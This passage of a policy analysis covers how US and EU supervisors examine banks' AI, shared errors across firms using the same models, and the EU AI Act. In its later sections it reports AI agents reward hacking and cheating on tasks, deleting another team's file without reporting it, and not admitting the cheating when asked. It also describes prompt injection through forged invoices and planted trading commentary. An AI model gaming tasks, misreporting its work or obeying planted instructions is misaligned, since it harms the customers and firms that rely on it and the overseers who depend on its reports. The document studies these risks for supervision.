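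The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was in April. A software maker can repair a browser flaw within days, but when the weakness is in the mathematics, banks have to replace the encryption itself. That takes years, and until they finish, attackers could use a published method against them. Anthropic has been more open when it saw less danger. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published in July 2026, describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use.

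Banks also need fewer details this time, because whichever older algorithm is affected, the remedy is to move to the newer quantum-resistant standards, which the companies say do not share the weaknesses. Supervisors mainly need to know how fast banks should move and what they should replace first. American and British cybersecurity authorities had set a goal of finishing the move by the start of 2031, while Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. An examiner could reasonably ask a bank why it is keeping to the later date. But neither the examiner nor the bank can work out which of the bank's systems should come first unless someone tells the examiner which algorithms are weak.

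## What US bank examiners are told to check in banks' AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued its first guidance on how examiners should review a bank's AI. The guidance shows roughly how much an examiner now has to understand, so it is a useful test of expertise.

The title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the federal government's name for AI, which was set by an executive order in September 2026. The OCC defines the term as everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This includes a bank's customer-service chatbot, so the term does not imply that banks use AI more intelligent than people.

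### Model risk management and what it leaves out

Long before chatbots, examiners were checking the statistical models that banks use to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look like fraud. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve told banks how to guard against models that are wrong or that staff misuse, which is called model risk management. Before a bank relies on a credit model, people who did not build it check its logic and data. If the model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank later counts how many did. The checkers also need enough knowledge and authority to get a bad model changed, which supervisors call "effective challenge".

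The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced this guidance in April 2026 with OCC Bulletin 2026-13, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should still normally validate a model before first using it, but they can make exceptions for urgent business needs if they add other safeguards. Vendor models also need validation, by the bank or an outsider. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and OCC (2026) stresses that it contains no enforceable standards.

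The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies described as novel and rapidly evolving. The old method fits these systems badly. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, points out that the agencies define a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates", whereas an agent takes actions. A bank can check an estimate against what later happened, but it also has to ask whether anyone authorised an action and whether the bank can undo it.

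Banks still have to manage the excluded systems through their own risk management and governance, according to a footnote quoted in Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*. For the next six months, detailed federal guidance therefore covered a model that scored car-loan applicants but not a language model that summarised the same applicants' files.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit but took a risk by not replacing it. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests its language models, and the bank would have to guess what they would accept. The piece also warns banks against reading too much into the word "guidance". The GAO, Congress's auditor, had concluded that the 2011 document was legally a rule.

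### The OCC's six pillars

The November framework partly fills this gap for the OCC's own examiners. The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them into six pillars, with a few components in more than one pillar.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank allows the system to do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
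| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testing, documentation, supplier risk, internal audit |

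The principle throughout is that controls should be stricter when the consequences of failure are worse, and that the sophistication of the technology matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. This principle suits bank examiners, who know a lot about what a wrong payment or a bad loan can do to a bank and much less about how to rank language models.

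The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI tool makes bad loans, the bank has a credit problem, and the examiners who understand lending should deal with it. This makes sensible use of existing expertise and keeps AI oversight from becoming a paperwork exercise for specialists. The drawback is that a bank may use one developer's model in lending, fraud detection and customer service, and record the risk in three different places. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists concentrations among the things a bank's internal reports may include, so an examiner can ask about them, but the OCC expressly does not require the bank to add up the risk across these uses.

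The framework's wording is cautious throughout, with controls that "could increase" and things that banks "may" document. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). They probably will anyway, since banks typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026). The OCC used AI to help write the framework and plans to update it regularly.

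### An agent that can start payments

Suppose a national bank offers its business customers an agent that reads and pays their invoices. The bank bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a developer's general-purpose model. An examiner who applied the OCC's components to this agent would need some facts that only the developer has.

| Check | What the examiner could ask | Facts that only the developer holds |
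|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Which accounts can the agent reach, and how much can it pay? | None |
| Risk tier | How much could go wrong, and could the bank get the money back? | **Some:** where the model's training data came from |
| Human control | Who approves payments, or can stop them in time? | None |
| Testing | Does the agent pay the right people, and can a forged invoice fool it? | **Some:** weaknesses the developer found in its own tests |
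| Monitoring | Would the bank notice if the agent began to behave differently? | **Some:** what changed in a new version of the model |
| Supplier | Do the developer and its subcontractors meet the bank's standards? | **Most:** its security, incidents and internal controls |
| Recovery | Can the bank switch the agent off and pay invoices another way? | **Some:** when the developer will withdraw the model |

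**Risk tier.** The bank can classify the agent by how serious and hard to reverse its decisions are, how much it does on its own, how broad its permissions are and how much other systems depend on it. An agent that moves customers' money would rank high on nearly all of these, and the examiner can check the ranking with ordinary knowledge of payments. The OCC's list also includes the model's origin, on which the bank can only repeat what the developer has disclosed.

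**Human control.** The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. If an AI agent prepares 2,000 payments a day and a clerk needs one minute to check each, approving them all takes more than 33 hours of work a day, enough to occupy at least four people full time. The bank will be tempted to approve only the large payments and watch the rest. But the OCC describes the person on the loop as having a practical ability to intervene, and an instant payment goes through within seconds. An examiner should therefore ask whether the bank delays payments long enough for someone to stop them, a question the bank has the facts to answer.

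**Testing.** An examiner needs to know something about AI to judge the bank's tests. A language model can respond differently to the same invoice on different days, so a single successful run proves little. If the bank tries 3,000 typical invoices and the agent handles all of them correctly, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. At 2,000 payments a day, that could still mean two wrong payments daily. The calculation also assumes that real invoices resemble the test ones, but a fraudster will deliberately send one that doesn't, for example by hiding an instruction in it to pay a different account. The bank can test for this, but the developer has probably seen far more such attacks, including some that worked.

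When the developer releases a new version, the bank's test results no longer describe the model it is using. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC allows for this, since the amount of validation may depend on how quickly a model changes and whether a third party keeps updating it. The bank can repeat its tests, but it cannot tell from the outside whether the developer changed something the tests do not cover.

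**Supplier checks.** Examiners were already asking about suppliers months before the framework. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) cites three people familiar with the examinations, who said in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve wanted to know how banks make sure that AI vendors and their subcontractors meet the banks' own standards. The agencies also asked whether banks had "kill switches", who had the authority to use them, and how a bank would leave a vendor after a security breach. A bank can answer the questions about kill switches and leaving a vendor itself. To answer the question about standards, it has to ask the software vendor, which has to ask the developer, so the examiner receives a document that the developer wrote about itself. In some cases US bank supervisors can examine the supplier's service, but this may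 not extend to the training of the model.

So a competent payments examiner with some grounding in statistics could do most of this work. More AI specialists at the OCC would help it judge whether a bank had tested for the attacks that matter, but they would not help much with facts the developer doesn't disclose.

### The state supervisors' playbook

State supervisors published their own framework seven weeks before the OCC. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), their national association, announced it on 16 September 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed financial companies such as mortgage lenders and money transmitters, none of which the OCC examines.

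State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Most of these banks are small, and the biggest US banks have national charters, so the states oversee a much smaller share of the money. The states' playbook for examining AI contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and a set of risk tiers. It includes the generative systems that the federal model risk guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By mid-November the states were making AI part of routine supervision, and banks had a clearer idea of how to document their use of it (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

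Publishing the questions especially helps small banks. A bank with a two-person technology department can send the list to its core provider before the examiner arrives, and a provider that receives the same list from several hundred banks has good reason to answer it properly. This may get more information out of providers than any one bank could.

Expertise is a bigger problem for the states, because each has its own agency and some are small. The CSBS has set up an AI advisory group with members from universities, the financial industry and nonprofits. The group can help write good questions for all the agencies, but it cannot join a state's examiners at a bank and judge the answers. The state and federal documents also don't cover the same topics for the same banks. A state-chartered bank has a federal supervisor too, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, but neither joined the OCC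 in issuing its framework.

### Do supervisors have the skills?

The broadest evidence is a survey spanning 151 countries, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance conducted with the BIS, the International Monetary Fund and other bodies, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Authorities lagged well behind firms in using AI, and only about a quarter collected data on its adoption in their industry. The researchers called the missing data an "empirical blind spot".

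The figures are a poor guide to any particular supervisor. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said at the report's launch that authorities in emerging economies often lack data and skills, and those countries make up much of a sample like this. The OCC and the Federal Reserve are better placed because they can ask every bank they examine about AI.

Fernández, Charnay and colleagues asked more directly about oversight, in research by S&P Global Ratings and the consultancy Digital Transformation Solutions. Between December 2025 and March 2026 they interviewed senior officials at six financial supervisors and one international institution, and drew on surveys of 174 private institutions and 148 supervisors. The results for supervisors were discouraging:

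- 54% said they were not sufficiently able to assess or oversee AI tools and models.
- 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation of any kind.
- 2% had generative AI in sustained use, while 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it.
- About 18% had a clear AI strategy, compared with 42% of financial companies in a separate survey.

The first of these is the most relevant to examining banks, but it is a supervisor's opinion of itself, and an agency that has barely looked at a bank's language models may not know what it is missing. Digital Transformation Solutions owns a platform for government technology, so it has some interest in the conclusion that supervisors should invest more. Still, the supervisors had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were.

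The gap between supervisors and banks in the use of generative AI matters less than it seems to. Supervisors must be able to defend their decisions in court, and many have old computer systems and slow purchasing rules, so they would adopt new tools later than banks even with excellent staff. But using AI could free examiners for harder work. One central bank that Fernández and colleagues interviewed has an AI agent that flags high-risk areas at supervised firms and suggests next steps to its analysts. The agent cut review time from a week to less than a day.

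US federal examiners are getting some training in AI. Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites the annual report in which the FFIEC, the examiners' coordinating council, says it offered several courses on AI and covered the subject at its yearly conference for technology examiners. That is a reasonable start, but taking a course is weak evidence that an examiner could challenge a bank's test results.

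Meanwhile, the agencies have been cutting staff. In 2025 the FDIC planned to reduce its workforce by about a fifth. That October, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the Board's supervision and regulation division would shrink by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. These figures do not show how many examiners will go, because the FDIC's covers all kinds of jobs and most of the Federal Reserve's examiners work for its regional Reserve Banks, which the October plan did not cover. But fewer people at headquarters means fewer specialists for regional examiners to call when a bank presents an unfamiliar system.

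### Should examiners have more power over AI?

Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* in July that Bowman wants supervisors to go easier on low-risk uses of AI. There are good reasons for this. A large bank may have hundreds of AI tools, and if it had to validate its meeting summaries as thoroughly as its lending decisions, it would either give up useful tools or do all the checks badly. Examiners also have limited time. The OCC's framework likewise ties the degree of control to the consequences. But the approach depends on somebody noticing when a bank starts using a low-risk tool for something new.

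Bowman is also trying to shape the international position. In a speech reprinted in *Regulatory Dispatch* (2026), she invited comments on the FSB's draft of sound practices for AI in finance, which she hoped would be finished by the end of the year. She has not ruled out changes in the US either, and said in May that supervisors should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

Others think examiners mostly have what they need. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though the agencies have not written rules for AI. The argument for waiting to write detailed rules is that they would soon be out of date. The three people who described the June examinations said AI was moving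 far faster than supervisors can learn about it and write rules. General principles last longer, and examiners can apply them to products nobody foresaw when the agencies wrote them.

In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, notes that they want lawmakers to go in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The OCC's framework, which came six weeks after the warning, partly addressed this complaint by covering agents, but it applies only to national banks and creates no duty that an attorney general or anyone else could enforce.

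Senator Elizabeth Warren has focused on what examiners can do once they find a problem. In October she asked the agencies to drop their new limits on criticising banks, which also make it harder to escalate a criticism, as Law360 notes.

The payment agent example supports her point. Suppose the examiner finds that the bank tested the agent on only 200 invoices. Even if it paid all of them correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 30 wrong payments a day. No customer has lost money yet, and the bank has broken no law. Under the OCC and FDIC's new rule, the examiner can order more testing only if the poor testing could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. At a large bank, 30 wrong payments a day might not count as material. The examiner would then have to record a "supervisory observation", which the bank can ignore.

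The agencies' complaint that examiners dwell too much on process is often fair for a drafting tool, but when an agent moves money, inadequate testing is the main warning anyone gets before a loss. The OCC could keep its limits for low-risk uses and let examiners issue binding findings on poor testing where its own framework rates the consequences of failure as high. That would be compatible with the lighter supervision Bowman wants and would give examiners a reason to learn how to judge a test.

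## Shared errors when many firms use the same model

An examiner who follows the OCC's framework looks at one bank at a time, but some risks of a shared model only appear when somebody compares banks. A shared model can fail all its users at once in three ways. It can go offline, as Amazon's cloud did in October 2025. An attacker can compromise it and reach many firms through it. Or it can keep running normally and give many firms the same wrong answer.

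Supervisors know the first two dangers from cloud computing, and their rules on recovery and security cover both. The third is newer, because a cloud host stores a bank's loan files but doesn't assess the borrowers. Researchers use the term "correlated errors" for cases that several firms get wrong in the same way because their systems share a model or resemble each other. These errors are harder to notice than an outage because nothing stops working and each one looks like an ordinary decision by a single firm.

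### Ten lenders and one applicant

If ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants who would have repaid, the number of such applicants who can't get a loan from any of them depends on how the lenders reach their decisions.

| How the lenders decide | Each lender's error rate | Chance that all ten reject the same sound applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 10% | One in ten billion |
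| All follow one model | 10% | 10% |
| One model settles 60% of cases, and each lender decides the rest independently | 10% | About 6% |

In the last row, all ten lenders accept the model's answer for the same 60% of applicants. The model wrongly rejects a tenth of the sound applicants in that group, so 6% of all sound applicants are refused by all ten lenders. Almost no sound applicants in the other 40% are. A sound applicant who gives up after three lenders has nearly the same chance of being refused by every lender they try, because a fourth lender that accepted the same model's answer would refuse them too.

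An examiner who visits any one of these lenders finds an error rate of 10% in all three situations. Even if examiners visited all ten lenders separately, every report could be satisfactory. To see the difference, someone has to compare how at least two lenders treated the same people. Out of 1,000 sound applicants, two independent lenders would both reject about 10. If a shared model settled 60% of their cases, they would both reject about 64.

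One in ten billion is too low a baseline, because real lenders were never independent. Many already use the same credit scores and credit bureau data. Sharing a language model could extend this overlap to work that lenders used to do differently, such as reading a business plan or an applicant's explanation for a missed payment.

### Why firms might choose a tool that leaves them worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared model does not always prevent more mistakes than it concentrates, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own staff. Greater accuracy is the usual defence of a shared model. Monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

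In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked person still available on its ranking.

In a simplified case, two firms hire from a pool with one outstanding candidate. Each firm's staff recognise this person half the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Any ranking that misses the person puts them near the bottom, and the three rankings, one from each firm's staff and one from the algorithm, are independent.

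| What the firms use | Firm A's chance of hiring the best candidate | Firm B's chance | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its staff | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Firm A gains by switching to the algorithm. Firm B then does better by switching too, because its chance of hiring the best candidate is 35% with the algorithm and 32.5% without it. Both firms now have a lower chance than when they started, and neither can improve it by going back alone. The best candidate had two separate chances of being recognised when the firms relied on their own staff, but has only one with a shared algorithm.

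Kleinberg and Raghavan proved the general result under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is still better, on average, than the second name on that list, so an independent ranking is useful. Second, a firm does better when the rival that chooses before it uses a less accurate method, because the rival is then less likely to take the best person. If both conditions hold, then however good the staff are, some more accurate algorithm exists that each firm would rationally adopt but that would leave the firms collectively worse off.

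Earlier warnings about monoculture were mostly about shocks, such as credit models that all failed when the economy turned. The theorem shows that a loss is also possible in ordinary times, but it does not show that the loss is large. In the simplified case, the firms are better off as a group once the algorithm recognises the best candidate more than 75% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss is in other theoretical models of monoculture.

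The theory also fits lending less well than hiring, because several lenders can approve the same borrower but only one firm can hire a given person. For a bank supervisor, the refusals in the ten-lender example are probably the more important problem, and greater accuracy does less to solve it. A model that wrongly rejects only 2% of sound applicants is better for nearly everyone, but if every lender follows it, that 2% cannot get a loan from any of them.

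### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Lenders can choose between models from several developers, which ought to reduce the risk. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards where many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

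| | Larger leaderboard | Smaller leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

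Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks, because a question can have one tempting wrong answer that a careful person would also choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from loan files, so Kim and colleagues ran a second test closer to a real decision. Twenty models from five developers scored 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. The researchers then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job.

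If 20 employers each picked a quarter of applicants at random to interview, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a different language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because the same quarter of applicants would get every interview. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than sharing one would, but the employers' decisions were still far from independent. Some of the 20% were not rejected in error, since their CVs were a poor fit for the job.

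The simulation also gives some support to firms that want the best model. In a version where each employer could hire only one person, employers as a group did best when they used the latest models from different developers, even though those models were more alike than models chosen at random. Among the arrangements with language models, employers did worst when they all used a single model picked at random. Accuracy and variety both affected the results, and accuracy sometimes mattered more.

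There is also some evidence of this pattern from real applicants, not just simulations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used records from pymetrics, a company that supplies screening models to employers. People who had applied for 2 to 13 jobs were considerably more likely to get the same result on every application than they would have been if the models' decisions were unrelated. These were not language models.

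Shared errors may also harm some groups more than others. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that, because language models share biases, people in some groups are more likely than others to be rejected by every employer. It contrasts this with an earlier study of human recruiters, in which discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between employers. An applicant rejected by one biased recruiter could try a fairer one, but that option disappears if every employer's software has the same bias.

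### Language models as traders

In markets, the concern is that many AI systems will buy or sell together. Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy each other, and experiments suggest that language models do this less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025) gave models a classic herding experiment first run on finance professionals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Chains of copying appeared in at most 9% of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20% of the humans'.

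*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) is also reassuring about prices. In simulated markets where human traders usually produce bubbles and crashes, language models mostly kept prices close to the asset's value. But the models' final results were more alike than those of human traders, which suggests that the models followed fewer distinct strategies.

Traders can make the same mistake without copying each other. Ten models that have no access to each other's trades can still misread the same news report in the same way. Low herding therefore does not rule out correlated error, and an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

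Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, directly measured how similarly language models behave. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each response that followed the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more their remaining behaviour moved together. Whether they came from the same developer made no clear difference.

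A formula in the paper shows why this matters for a market. If each of N traders has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two traders is ρ, the variance of their average error is:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Adding traders shrinks the second term but not the first. In the experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021, and about 0.010 of it would remain however many models took part. With ten models, the variance of the average would still be about half that of a single model, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent.

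Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset, in which language models traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, a larger share of them brought the price closer to the true value. When every model also received the same eight pieces of false commentary each round, claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, a larger share of them pushed the price further from the true value. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error was then five to seven times that in a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, though all three always did so when the commentary was neutral.

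These results have limits. The false commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured how readily the models follow planted instructions. The link between capability and similarity is based on only seven models, compared in 21 pairs, and none were among the strongest available in late 2026. Some of the shared behaviour may have been a sensible reaction to recent price trends or analysts' views, which the scenarios also varied. The experiments also don't establish how models behave in a crisis, when a supervisor would worry most. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that nobody has tested whether AI agents follow the crowd more when markets are under stress.

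Still, Kim et al. and Ross et al. used quite different methods, and both found that better models resemble each other more. This complicates the usual remedy for concentration risk, which is to use more than one supplier. A bank with contracts at two developers can keep working if one has an outage, but the second model may repeat many of the first one's errors.

### A tendency that comes with the model

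A shared model can also spread the same behavior across firms. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures what AI researchers call reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task by finding a shortcut that looks like success without doing the job properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

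*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Two banks could buy the same payment agent from the same vendor, with the same instructions and controls, but with one version built on GPT-6.2 Astra and the other on Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent would probably be much more likely than the other to mark a failed reconciliation as complete. That difference would come from how the developers trained the models, so a bank could guard against the tendency but couldn't remove it, and every other firm using the same model would start with it too.

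The rates are not forecasts for banking, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and a bank's tasks may offer more or fewer shortcuts. Gray Swan measured 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released within a week of Neon, so a bank could more than double its exposure by switching between two new Google models. An examiner who wants to know about this risk should therefore ask for the exact version as well as the developer's name.

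Relying on an AI agent's own account of its work would be unwise. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

### Do firms' own data and controls make them different?

The main objection is that no two firms use a model in the same way. One lender adds its own lending policy to the instructions, another trains the model further on its past loans, and a third lets the model summarise files but leaves the decision to staff. If these differences are large enough, ten lenders sharing a model could behave almost as differently as if each used its own.

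Two studies support part of the objection. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreated a laboratory market with six traders and fifty rounds, and found that different language models behaved very differently. It suggests that earlier results looked stable partly because the experiments used too few kinds of model. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that written instructions can steer AI traders, and proposes that regulators could use such instructions to make markets more stable. If prompts can steer models, firms that use different prompts should get different behaviour from the same model.

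Other evidence suggests that these differences often reduce shared errors less than firms might expect. Kim and colleagues cite work in which changing prompts and settings did not eliminate the similarity among a single model's outputs. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that strict instructions cut cheating by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%, a large reduction that still left some cheating.

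Firms may also share the interface that presents options to their AI systems. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) studies the order in which an AI system receives a list of credit options. The order is unrelated to which option is best, but earlier research shows that language models often favour certain positions in a list. The study compares markets where every borrower's system receives the same order with markets where six orders are spread among the borrowers. It finds that counting the different models in use overstates how much the decisions differ. A popular software vendor could therefore create correlated errors through the layout of its product, even if its customers chose different models.

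In the ten-lender example, if the lenders' own data and policies halve the share of cases that the model settles, from 60% to 30%, the chance that all ten wrongly refuse a sound applicant also halves. About 3% of sound applicants would still be unable to borrow from anyone.

Independent review reduces shared errors much more. Suppose all ten lenders follow the model, but staff at each one review every refusal and correct half of the wrong ones. If reviewers at different lenders judge independently, the chance that all ten wrongly refuse the same applicant falls from one in ten to about one in 10,000 (10% multiplied by one half ten times).

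The objection is therefore strongest where a firm has people or systems that can judge the model's output independently. Reviewers who see the model's recommendation first, or who have only a minute for each file, tend to agree with it. A second AI model may also be an unreliable reviewer, because different models share many errors. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models that graded other models' answers often marked a wrong answer as right because they had made the same mistake.

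An examiner can check at a single bank whether staff review the model's decisions independently. The bank can show how often its staff overturn the model's refusals and whether they reach a view before they see the model's answer. It can also add known mistakes to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The examiner won't learn from these checks what other lenders do, but ten banks with independent review need much less monitoring as a group than ten banks without it.

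### What supervisors can measure

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) notes that the OECD, the FSB and the BIS all list correlated model behaviour among the ways AI could amplify financial weaknesses. However, the FSB's monitoring report of October 2025 found that only a limited number of the authorities it surveyed collected any data on AI-related market correlations, and a few simply asked firms to rank herding against other risks. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often.

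The FSB says that direct indicators, such as stress test results or a measure of how AI models interact, are not currently available. It suggests three substitutes:

| Substitute measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many firms use each of the common models, and what features and training data those models share | Where firms might behave alike | Different models can make the same mistakes, and firms can use one model differently |
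| Statistical links between AI adoption and price swings or correlations | Whether markets with more AI move together more | Many other things move prices, and firms disclose little about their AI |
| How much AI systems do without human approval in key markets | Where nobody would stop a shared mistake in time | It shows how far an error could spread but not whether firms share one |

Counting models is difficult because firms classify them differently. The FSB found that when financial firms buy a model and adapt it, some report it as a supplier's model and others as their own. Supervisors who add up these reports will miss some of the overlap between firms.

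The FSB mentions Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) as an example of the statistical approach. They examined share trading during ChatGPT outages and found links between the outages and trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. Because an outage takes the tool away from every user at once, it offers a rare chance to see how much the tool was affecting the market, but it can't show whether the users had been making the same errors.

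The FSB also said there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes, though it warned that this could change quickly. That was a fair summary in 2025, but the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring when so few authorities are looking for it.

Later official statements have not closed the gap. Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, said in a November presentation that existing frameworks address many of the weaknesses but that gaps in the data call for more work. A month later, a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, said that firms with similar models might behave more alike and become harder to supervise. The Bank of England's work on whether AI agents might all trade in the same direction comes closest to a direct test, but it concerns markets, not loan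 refusals.

Ross and colleagues call for "population-level correlation audits", which would test many models together as well as individually. Bank supervisors could use their existing powers to try something similar for lending. In a horizontal examination, they could send the same 1,000 test files to ten lenders, have each lender run them through its full process, and count how many creditworthy applicants several lenders reject. Unlike a count of contracts, the results would reflect each lender's own data, prompts and reviewers.

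The hardest part would be knowing which applicants are creditworthy. Lenders learn whether people repay only if they accept them, so files from past loans leave out the people whom every lender refused. Supervisors could partly solve this by using borrowers whom one lender refused and another accepted, or by writing fictional files on which experienced loan officers agree. They would also have to repeat the exercise when the models change.

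If such a test found a common error, the supervisor would still need the developer's help to find the cause. The supervisor also could not send test files to insurers or tenant-screening companies, which may use the same model to assess an applicant whom ten banks have wrongly refused.

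## How the EU AI Act divides work between the AI Office and financial supervisors

An EU financial supervisor that needs a developer's help to explain a shared error can ask for it through the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives the Commission sole power over the companies that develop general-purpose models, and the Commission exercises that power through the AI Office. The Act leaves the riskiest uses of AI in finance to the supervisors that already oversee the firms. One unfair loan decision can therefore involve both the AI Office and a financial supervisor.

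### Who oversees what

Most of the Act's duties for firms apply only to uses it lists as high-risk. The listed uses specific to finance are judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not include fraud detection.

*Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, makes the national financial supervisor the "market surveillance authority" for high-risk systems that a financial firm supplies or uses in direct connection with its financial services. A bank's CV-screening tool is also high-risk, but another authority oversees it because hiring is not a financial service. A country may also assign the financial cases to a different body if it ensures coordination. The Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives financial supervisors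 all the Act's enforcement powers and lets them fit the work into their normal supervision. An examiner could therefore check a credit-scoring tool under both the Act and banking law on the same visit.

The Commission's powers over model developers are in four other articles:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from the developer |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with its own staff or outside experts |
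| 93 | Require the developer to meet its duties or reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

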